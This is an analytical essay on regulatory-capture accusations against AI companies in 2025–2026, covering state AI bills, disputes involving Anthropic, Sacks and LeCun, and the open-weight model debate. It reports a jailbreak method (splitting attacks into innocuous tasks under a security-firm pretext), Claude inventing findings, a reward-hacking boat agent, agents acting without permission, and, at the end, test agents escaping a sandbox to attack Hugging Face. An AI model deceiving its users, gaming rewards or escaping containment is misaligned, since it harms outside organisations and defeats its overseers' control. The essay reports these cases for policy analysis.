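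Tran and colleagues did not record whether a comment asked for stricter or weaker rules, so they can't distinguish exclusionary from weakening capture. They could not measure whether the citations influenced anyone, because many of the proposals have not yet produced a rule. The language model also missed some citations and invented others. On a hand-checked sample, its combined score for accuracy and completeness was between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1.

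### Ball on regulatory barriers

Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, wrote in 2025 that the technology industry had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". This claim did not help his argument against a central AI regulator, which he could have strengthened by saying that AI companies would capture it. He was more worried that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would use a regulator to hold back a technology that threatened their work.

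Ball offers little evidence for the claim. His footnote cites an article by the legal scholar Lina Khan on how Amazon grew by working around existing competition law. The article shows one company exploiting old rules, but it doesn't survey what companies lobbied for. Exceptions to the claim include Zuckerberg's 2019 call for more laws like the GDPR and Microsoft's 2023 proposal for licences in its own line of business. Ball's alternative also had advantages for incumbents, because developers that volunteered for oversight by private bodies would have been protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

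Lobbying on the state bills mostly supports Ball's view. Large developers and investors fought the strictest bill, and none of the six companies in the table is known to have asked a state to license AI models or to lower a threshold to cover smaller competitors.

### Weakening capture and its limits

The state record supports weakening capture, in which companies water down rules, much better than exclusionary capture, in which they use rules to keep out competitors. The bills that companies accepted lacked the ban on releasing dangerous models found in the bills they fought, and the largest fines were reduced to amounts trivial for those companies. OpenAI's support for a liability shield is further evidence of weakening capture. The main exception is the audit requirement in SB 315, but it applies only to companies above a revenue threshold, which makes it a poor tool for excluding startups.

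This is stronger evidence that companies tried to capture regulation in order to weaken it than that they succeeded, because it is uncertain whether industry influence caused the changes and whether the changes harmed the public. Newsom had his own reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and some independent critics thought the bill would have damaged open research for little gain in safety. The changes to the RAISE Act are the best candidate for successful capture, because the legislature had already approved stricter terms and the industry was closely involved in the negotiations that followed. But Hochul may also have had the legitimate aim of matching New York's law to California's.

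Public positions can't settle these questions. Federal lobbying reports list amounts, subjects and the offices contacted, but lobbyists don't have to disclose what they asked for, and the reports don't cover lobbying of state governments in California, New York or Illinois. A company can also endorse a bill while its trade association lobbies against it. Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the biggest members had the most control over what such associations do.

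Wei and colleagues state that many companies that support AI regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private". The claim is plausible, but they cite only two press articles for it. One is Perrigo's account of OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, so it adds no independent case to the evidence from 2022. The most useful documents on the state laws would be the amendments that companies sent to Hochul's office between June and December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their support for the RAISE Act only after the ban on dangerous releases was removed, and it is unclear from their public statements whether either company had asked for that change.

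## The accusations against Anthropic in 2025

In October 2025, the White House's AI adviser accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulation. Two weeks earlier, California's governor had signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. In November, Yann LeCun made a similar accusation after Anthropic reported a hacking campaign. Both men were responding to a warning about AI, which raises the question of how much a company's interest in regulation should affect trust in its warnings.

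### Clark's speech and Sacks's reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave the first warning in a speech at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) called modern AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid of it, partly because Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of noticing that it was an AI system and AI tools were already writing useful parts of the code for their successors. He also recalled an experiment that he and Dario Amodei had described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an agent to score points in a boat-racing game, and instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles to hit the same target, repeatedly setting itself on fire.

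The boat example is the most useful of these for a sceptic, because the two men published it about four years before they founded Anthropic. It shows that an agent can pursue a badly chosen goal, but it doesn't show that such agents are dangerous.

Clark asked for very little regulation. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data about jobs, child safety and misaligned systems, and he did not mention licences or open-weight models. A suspicious reader could point to one passage where he said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and that people should have policy ideas ready for it.

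David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

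Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the charge and stressed his common ground with Vice President JD Vance, and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) described the idea that AI safety is merely a commercial tactic as convenient for people in Washington who want faster development.

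Almost everyone in this exchange had an interest in the outcome. Clark and Amodei had a large financial stake in Anthropic, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes Sacks as both a venture capitalist and an official. Investors in startups generally gain from lighter rules, and Sacks also spoke for an administration that opposed state AI laws.

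Sacks's claim about the states has little support. State legislators wrote the safety bills, and Anthropic asked for lighter requirements in SB 1047 and criticised the RAISE Act as too broad. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, which exempts almost every startup from most of its requirements.

Sacks's claim about a hidden strategy is harder to test because it concerns motives. He repeated it in August 2026, and Fortune (2026) explained the strategy as a plan to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with. But OpenAI, Google and Meta can afford compliance at least as easily as Anthropic. The plan would make more sense if aimed at open-weight developers, as LeCun alleged a month after Sacks's first post.

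### How much an interest should count

Sacks's argument has a gap. If Anthropic gains when lawmakers fear AI, its warnings to them that AI is dangerous are weaker evidence than a disinterested expert's would be, but the warnings could still be true.

Probability theory shows how much weaker. The odds that a danger is real are the chance that it is real divided by the chance that it isn't. After hearing a warning, a listener should update them as follows:

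new odds = old odds × P(warning | real) / P(warning | not real).

The two probabilities are the chance that this particular witness would give the warning if the danger were real, and the chance that they would give it if it were not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the listener first thinks the danger has a 20% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 4.

| Witness | Would warn if the danger is real | Would warn if it is not | Chance of danger after the warning |
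|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Company that gains from fear | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Company that always warns | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Even if a company would warn of a danger whether or not it was real, a listener who thought the danger 20% likely should still think so after hearing the warning. The warning would be a reason to worry less only if the company were more likely to give it when the danger was not real, and a profit motive alone gives no reason to think that. A listener who drops from 20% to near zero on learning of Anthropic's financial interest is therefore mistaken.

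The same formula applies to the accusers. If an investor would describe any call for regulation as regulatory capture, the listener learns nothing new when the investor does so again. If Anthropic's and Sacks's statements both deserve little weight, the listener's estimate returns to 20%, and the listener needs other evidence.

That evidence can still come from an interested party if outsiders can check it. A company's computer logs can be accurate even if the company profits from them, though it can choose which logs to release.

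### The espionage report

LeCun was responding to Anthropic's warning in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, released on 13 November 2025. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A "handful" of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

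The hackers had built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting the break-in and deciding what to steal. The hackers were directing the agents, so this was deliberate misuse, not a case of agents going rogue.

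Anthropic's headline claim was that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, but the company did not define this precisely. It wrote that the AI did 80–90% of "tactical work" and that people supplied 10–20% of "total effort", which may not be the same measure. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the human did between 1% and 14% of the work, not counting the time it took to build the framework.

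Some details were embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes them more credible. Its safeguards failed to stop the group at first. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some of them, including passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. But Anthropic used the report to recommend Claude for cyber defence, and the story was partly good publicity because it suggested that Claude was capable enough for spies to want it.

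### LeCun's charge

After Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting strict rules. He thought the aim was to regulate open-weight models out of existence. The Decoder noted that Sacks had made a similar accusation. LeCun had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind of much the same thing in 2023.

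The espionage report is a strange document to use to seek restrictions on open-weight models. In it, Anthropic asked for better detection, more sharing of threat information and stronger safeguards, but not for any such restrictions. The model misused in the campaign was Anthropic's own closed model. If the campaign supports a new rule, the most obvious one would require companies like Anthropic to check their customers and watch for misuse.

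LeCun still had some reason to worry about how people would use the report. Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing and ban their accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. In 2026 Google's security researchers linked suspected activity of this kind to an alleged Chinese hacking group. According to SiliconANGLE, the group was running open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, where the companies that monitor commercial AI services couldn't see what it was doing. Such cases strengthen the argument for restricting open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that closed-model companies would benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models.

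But a benefit to Anthropic is not evidence of its aim. In July 2026 Amodei said that he did not support a ban on open-weight models, though he wanted mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Such tests could heavily burden open developers without eliminating them. Amodei's denial deserves less weight because he has a stake in the matter, but LeCun offered no private letter or proposed amendment that would contradict it.

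LeCun also had interests at stake, since his employer, Meta, had relied on releasing open models, although he was reportedly preparing to leave. His later conduct suggests that he believed what he said. When the American government blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, he compared the restriction to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). His belief in spreading knowledge led him to defend access to a competitor's closed models.

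### What security researchers doubted

LeCun's complaint about the quality of the evidence had more support than his claim about Anthropic's aim. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", the digital traces that let other organisations recognise an attack. He added that the hackers used standard techniques that defenders could already detect. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That may have helped them protect themselves, but the public could not check Anthropic's claim.

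Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had stepped in, and how reliable Claude's results had been.

Others were harsher. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". It also quotes Dan Tentler, founder of a security company, who doubted that attackers could get AI models to do things nobody else could. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice them. She suggested they might have wanted attention.

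Klein himself made the campaign sound less automatic than Anthropic's summary had. He told CyberScoop that people built the framework, which was the hardest part, and that a person reviewed Claude's findings before Claude moved to the next stage. He estimated that the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people. That estimate is more informative than the 80–90% figure because it compares the attack with what the hackers could have done without Claude.

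Anthropic also corrected its public summary the next day. It had written that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak, but Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Some of the exaggeration came from journalists. CyberScoop's article opens by reporting that Anthropic said the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said that the group targeted about 30 and broke into a handful.

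These criticisms justify doubt about how autonomous the attack was, but none of them shows that the attack did not happen. Card's remark about marketing has the same gap as Sacks's argument.

### What later evidence confirmed

No later public source has independently confirmed this campaign. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists it under several techniques, but all of those entries cite the same source. ComplexDiscovery, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mentions an unnamed developer's 80–90% figure from November 2025, then says that Anthropic "separately" found an espionage campaign. These are almost certainly the same case, so readers could easily mistake one company's claim for two. ASIS International quotes the safety report's explanation that data on how governments use AI is often classified, which makes outside checks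 difficult.

There is much better evidence that attacks of this kind occur. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws on Google's own investigations of break-ins, describes hackers moving from early experiments with AI to large-scale use. In *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Morris recounts one of Google's cases from the second quarter of 2026, in which an attacker broke into a cloud account, then used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions for agents to build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

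Alger (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig found a similar case that May. An AI agent exploited a vulnerable program, collected cloud passwords, used them to find a key to another machine and copied a database it could reach from there. Sysdig and Google both have a commercial interest in the subject. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, and Google sells security services and AI models and has invested in Anthropic. However, both relied on their own investigations rather than on Anthropic's claims.

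There is also evidence from people who do not sell AI or security products. AISI, the British government's AI testing body, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission in July 2026. The Trump administration had a political interest in playing down the danger, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how it went from dismissing safety concerns to arranging government reviews of new models in less than a year, while the National Security Agency used one such model to search Microsoft's products for weaknesses.

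The evidence on full autonomy is more mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* found in early 2026 that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, according to TechInformed. Later that year Google still called the change incremental and had not yet seen attackers use a fully automatic system to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets, SecurityBrief Asia reports. Anthropic was therefore right about where hacking was heading, but it had made this case sound more automatic than it was, as its critics said.

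### Two scholarly versions of the charge

Two papers from 2025 make more careful arguments about safety and capture than Sacks or LeCun did, and they point in nearly opposite directions.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he defines as powerful organisations using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves". He describes the injustices that captured rules could cause and criticises several proposed remedies. He is warning about what could happen, and the history of airline licensing supports the warning. This is a good reason to examine who would pay for a safety rule before passing it.

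But the potential for capture doesn't show that any existing law is captured, or whether a danger is serious enough to justify risking capture. Metcalf's definition also fits exclusionary capture better than weakening capture. A company that persuades a governor to veto a safety bill has not used a regulation to enrich itself, although it may have harmed the public just as much. Judging by the state bills, weakening capture was the more common problem.

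Yew and Judge (2025) come closer to the second problem in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They argue that companies use safety and privacy technology to reduce their legal obligations. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's account of how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to keep those networks outside copyright law. They distinguish two methods that companies use.

One is avoidance, in which a company designs a system so that an existing law may not apply. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertising with purchases in shops. The companies presented the encryption as privacy protection, but it also supported an argument that they were not sharing personal data in the legal sense.

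The other method is to influence future laws. Companies tell the public that their tests for dangerous AI abilities are rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies, but when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies say the science of testing is too immature. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which he called the field's immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

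That letter weakens Sacks's accusation, because a company that wanted strict rules to exclude competitors would be unlikely to ask for looser ones. Yew and Judge's account also applies to LeCun's side, since they count open release among the practices that companies use to obtain lighter duties. Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law contains a partial exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, sought similar exceptions in SB 1047.

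They show that companies made these requests and that some laws changed accordingly, but not that the requests caused the changes. Amodei's point about testing was also largely true, even though it suited Anthropic. Anderljung and colleagues had conceded in 2023 that tests for dangerous abilities were at an early stage, and a test can give a company good reason to be cautious without being reliable enough to justify a fine.

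Voluntary policies did not prevent binding laws for long, either. SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both passed with Anthropic's support. Yew and Judge's concern is still partly justified, since companies write their own safety plans under these laws.

Yew and Judge treat whether the technologies protect people as a separate question, and they don't claim that the technologies fail to do so. This makes their paper fairer than most accusations of capture. It also limits what a regulator can conclude from it, because an exemption for a technology that works may be good policy even if a company profits from it.

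### When the charge is fair

A charge of regulatory capture is fair when it concerns a particular rule. The critic should say which duty would hurt competitors, show that the company asked for it, and explain why a less burdensome rule would address the danger equally well. Sacks could have made such a case by naming a provision of SB 53 that a startup would struggle to meet. Such a case could succeed even if the danger were real, because companies can use a true warning to promote a bad rule.

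Critics can also fairly cite a company's interest as a reason to demand better evidence. Beaumont did something close to this when he asked for traces of the attack that others could examine. A company that wants the public to act on its warnings should expect such requests and publish as much as it safely can. Anthropic partly did this in a later threat report (Anthropic, 2026), where it tried to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack, roughly as Easterly had asked.

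Anyone who answers a factual question with this charge is evading the question. Whether hackers used Claude to break into government agencies depends on what happened on those agencies' computers, not on Anthropic's views on regulation. Anthropic's defenders would make the same mistake if they dismissed LeCun's doubts about the evidence because he worked for Meta.

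## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

In 2025 LeCun accused Anthropic of trying to regulate open-weight models out of existence, but he could not point to a rule that would do so. In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Most of the largest American technology companies signed a letter against such restrictions, but Anthropic refused. Companies that sell closed models find accusations of regulatory capture harder to answer on this issue than on any other, because their commercial interest and their safety argument both favour limits on open models.

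An open-weight model competes directly with paid access to a closed one. Any cloud company can host it, and competition among hosts pushes the price of using it towards the cost of the computing power. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that strong open models cut the profit margins of companies that develop closed models, which leaves those companies less money for their next models and lowers their value to investors.

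The safety argument is also serious, because a developer can't monitor or switch off a model that people have downloaded. A rogue agent that depends on a closed model stops when the developer cuts its access, but one running on a downloaded copy can continue until someone finds the machine.

### How a general rule reaches open models

A licensing law can exclude open-weight models without mentioning them. Suppose, as an invented example, that Congress requires a licence for every model above a certain level of capability. Licensed developers must pass a safety test, watch for misuse and withdraw a model if a serious fault appears. An American company that wants to publish the weights of such a model would run into trouble as follows:

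1. The law covers the model because of what it can do. It makes no difference that the company is small or gives the model away.
2. A closed developer can submit its model for testing together with the filters that block dangerous requests. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a careful examiner would test the open model without them. The same underlying model could pass as a closed product and fail as an open one.
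3. The company can't watch for misuse, because people who run the model on their own machines have no account with it.
4. If a fault appears, the company can take down its own download page, but it can't delete other people's copies.
5. The company knows all this before it applies, so it keeps the model closed, publishes a weaker one or gives up.

The second step reflects a real difference in risk, so the outcome isn't necessarily unfair. But it means a company can sincerely support "the same rules for open and closed models" and still benefit when those rules remove its open competitors.

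Legislators can avoid this by limiting the duty to withdraw a model to copies that the company controls. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced that summer, takes this approach. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, large companies would have to be able to shut down a model or cut off its users in a crisis, but only if they host the model. Fines could reach about $20 million a day. The exemption protects open developers but leaves out the models hardest to stop. Supporters of open models also worry that Congress could later remove the exemption.

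Axios points out in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that American regulators can't directly control a Chinese company's release of an open-weight model. A licence would therefore be a poor barrier to entry unless the government also stopped American customers from using foreign models.

### Kimi K3 and the Nvidia letter

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Only models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher on one widely used index of benchmarks. Interconnects put the gap between Chinese and American models at perhaps three to five months, while thezvi guessed six in *On Kimi K3*. Moonshot charged only modestly less for access than its American competitors, but once the weights were public, other companies could offer the model too.

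Within days the press reported that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. According to Just Security, the options being discussed included emergency powers to restrict commercial transactions, a ban on government use, warning letters from financial regulators and informal pressure on companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions over distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which he called theft. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objected that the alleged offences were fraudulent access to American models and chip smuggling, neither of which depends on publishing weights.

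On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

Two days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can easily trace or reverse modified copies. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power.

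OpenAI and Google signed the next day, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories.

The late signatures are weak evidence of what OpenAI and Google wanted, because the companies gave up almost nothing by signing. The letter also allowed for "targeted" measures against unlawful copying of closed models, so OpenAI could sign it and keep complaining about distillation.

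In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Willison (2026) quotes his private email, which came to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Altman thought the release would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it hard for newcomers to find investors. He was describing how a free product could create a barrier to entry without regulation. The email doesn't explain why OpenAI signed the letter four years later, but it shows that a company can favour openness in order to hold back competitors.

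### Ball's remark about official warnings

Dean Ball, who wrote in 2025 that technology companies rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors, later worked on AI policy in the White House and then joined OpenAI. In a 17 July post about Kimi K3, reproduced in onusoz (2026), Ball guessed that the administration would eventually see that its best strategy was to "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. He argued that this would not require a ban, because regulated companies would stay away if agencies warned, for example, that the models might contain backdoors. He added that such a warning "needn't be that well justified".

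Such a warning could work even on a bank that doesn't believe its regulator. If the bank expects awkward questions at its next inspection, it can avoid them by using an American closed model. Website owners behaved similarly in 2018, when the GDPR made them cautious and they kept Google and dropped its competitors.

David Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, which would benefit his new employer. The entrepreneur Will Manidis read the post as a call to remove a cheaper competitor from the American market. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), Ball replied that he was not recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI". He also pointed out that several federal departments had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, responded by calling Ball a "village idiot"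 and said that Congress had restricted some uses of one Chinese company's models through an ordinary law.

The post mostly supports Ball's account, since he wrote "I would guess" and "I'd assume they will do some version of this". But he also called the strategy the administration's best one and discussed how much pressure to apply, so Sacks had some reason to ask. The idea did not originate with OpenAI. Interconnects quotes an Axios report that in 2025 the National Security Agency and a White House office considered an advisory about Chinese AI companies that would have discouraged American firms from using their models. Sacks offered no evidence that OpenAI had asked for such warnings. OpenAI had an interest in the policy Ball described, but that doesn't show that his forecast was a request.

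### Anthropic's refusal

In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He wrote that this danger did not depend on whether anyone published the weights.

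Amodei's second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would be misaligned. Open weights could make these risks worse because developers cannot withdraw them after release. But criminals would ignore a ban on American businesses using open-weight models, and Amodei conceded that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

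He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He would not sign the letter because he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce.

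Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt (2026), summarised this position as opposing a ban on open models while asking the government to ban everything that makes good ones possible. He accepted that the chip controls were not aimed at a competing business model, but argued that the distillation crackdown adds nothing to safety, because testing would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it. He also warned that mandatory testing could become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford.

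Masnick overlooks why Amodei wanted to stop distillation. It lets Chinese companies do more with fewer chips, and a safety test in the United States would do nothing about a model that the Chinese army uses in secret. But this reason is a poor fit for a crackdown on distillation. Amodei mainly feared that China would overtake the United States, yet he wrote in the same statement that distillation can only bring China within a few months of the lead, which is close enough to take Anthropic's customers. The commercial case for the crackdown is therefore stronger than the national security case, though a company may also reasonably object when others copy its product in breach of its terms.

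The crackdown would not amount to a ban, either. According to both Ball and Interconnects, distillation could explain only a small part of Kimi K3's performance, so Chinese developers could probably still build strong open models without it. The Nvidia letter's signatories had themselves accepted targeted action against unlawful copying.

Masnick's objection to testing holds for some models but not others. Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, so small developers would not pay for tests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also read his position as much narrower than a ban. For the most capable open models, whether the objection holds depends on whether examiners test them with or without their safeguards, which Amodei did not specify. He did say that testing should be used to determine whether open models are riskier.

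The statement also left out what should happen to a model that fails testing. In a June essay, quoted in *Did Anthropic Ask for This?*, Amodei had written that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks. He limited this power to four kinds of risk and wanted protection against political favouritism. Mandatory testing with a power to block deployment is close to licensing, and an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities could probably never pass. Masnick would have been right to say that Anthropic's conditions could amount to a ban on the strongest open models, though not on open models in general.

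Whether Anthropic wants these conditions in order to exclude competitors is a separate question. A testing law would bind American open-weight developers immediately, but it would bind Moonshot only if China cooperated, as Amodei admitted when he wrote that testing would have to be global. Anthropic's customers could switch to Chinese models unless the government also restricted those models. A company that wanted a profitable barrier to competition would therefore have wanted that restriction most, but Anthropic said publicly that it would not help.

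That is decent evidence against exclusionary capture, though Anthropic's private lobbying could contradict it. The only private statement to surface is hearsay. Fortune reported that an investor named Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Even if Amodei said this, the remark shows confidence in Anthropic's technology and isn't about a rule.

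### The interests behind the letter

The companies that signed the letter had at least as much money at stake as Anthropic.

| Company | What it sells or owns | What it gains or loses from open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Sells chips to the companies that train open models and to those that run them |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Cloud computing | Earn money from hosting open models, but also have stakes in closed developers |
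| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Shares in startups | Their startups pay less for AI |
| Replit | Software built on AI models | Pays less for AI and can change suppliers |
| OpenAI, Google | Mostly closed models | Lose customers to cheaper models |
| Anthropic | Closed models only | Loses customers to cheaper models |

Nvidia has a second motive, because Anthropic is a major customer for the AI chips that Google and Amazon design to compete with Nvidia's. A policy that takes business from Anthropic therefore also hurts Nvidia's rivals. Thezvi says that the signatories want competition in the products they buy but not in the ones they sell. Nvidia, for instance, keeps much of the software for its chips closed.

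Some supporters of open models also want public money. Ball wrote that while he was in government, people lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models and give them away. Ball now works for a company that would compete with those free models, so his account may be biased, but it is consistent with the letter's request for wider access to computing power.

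State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon would gain from Anthropic's success, but it signed a letter opposing restrictions that would have helped Anthropic, presumably because it can also make money by hosting open models.

### The added risk and the cost of restrictions

People also misuse closed models, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, so the relevant risk is how much open weights add. Google's researchers suspect that hackers have run open-weight models in stolen cloud accounts, where AI companies can't see how the models are used.

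Attackers get a capability from open models some months after closed models reach it. The British government's AISI put the delay at four to seven months for narrow cyber tasks, down from six to ten months a year earlier, according to thezvi. Those figures predate Kimi K3. On one longer simulated attack, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed Anthropic model less than seven months older. Defenders therefore have a few months to fix the weaknesses that the best closed models can find, and that period seems to be getting shorter.

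The evidence about Kimi K3 itself was mixed. Early users found no sign of safeguards against misuse in biology or hacking, and Moonshot did not submit the model for the White House's voluntary review. But one security researcher found it worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his own tests. Evidence about biological weapons is thinner, because nobody routinely tests open models for this.

Interconnects thought that even releasing the weights of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model with the strongest reputation for hacking, would have done relatively little harm in July 2026. Thezvi disagreed about Mythos, but gave only a 10% chance that people would come to regret Kimi K3's release and about a 2% chance that it would be a rather serious mistake. These are personal guesses, and both writers expected the danger to grow as models improve.

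The letter's signatories and Masnick both compared open weights with open-source software, whose code many people can inspect and fix. The comparison works poorly for misuse. Someone who runs an old, faulty version of a web server mainly endangers their own system, but an attacker with an old version of a dangerous model endangers other people and has good reason to refuse the update.

Restrictions would also harm safety in some ways. The Next Web reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, American closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which reviewed more than 17,000 actions. A ban on Chinese models would have taken that tool from the defenders but not from criminals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research",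 because researchers can modify and study open models more freely. Developers of closed models could make up for part of this loss by giving researchers access to their models' inner workings, but the developers would decide which researchers got it.

Many businesses would also have to change suppliers. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) says that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones. The firm has an interest in making the number look large, but Just Security also says that American companies widely use Chinese models.

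### Narrower limits on Chinese models

Some critics in Congress worry about American companies using Chinese models. Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican, has warned that hidden weaknesses in these models endanger Americans' data and businesses. Amodei worries about different dangers.

The government could keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while supporting American open-weight models, which would be a much narrower response than a general ban. A hidden flaw in a model could harm the company that uses it, so the government has a reason to keep such models out of power stations. These limits would not stop an attacker from downloading the same models.

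Closed American developers would gain some customers from the policy, as they would have from the warnings Ball predicted. Contractors that don't want to run two systems might drop Chinese models from the rest of their business too. But the policy would also help American open developers, including companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

The limits of a ban would be hard to define. The Atlantic Council asked in the summer how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a later version hosted in Europe. A contractor would need an answer before using any product built on such a model. American open-weight models would avoid this problem, but the most capable of them would be the first open models to face the mandatory tests that Anthropic wants.

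## The Hugging Face incident and the call to slow down

The disputes over licences, audits and open models all depend on whether AI agents can escape control. The best evidence that they can comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In September Dario Amodei cited the attack in an essay that urged the leading developers to slow down together. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so his plan needed government help.

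### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI, agents in the test began reaching the public internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also attacked one other outside service. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its models were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

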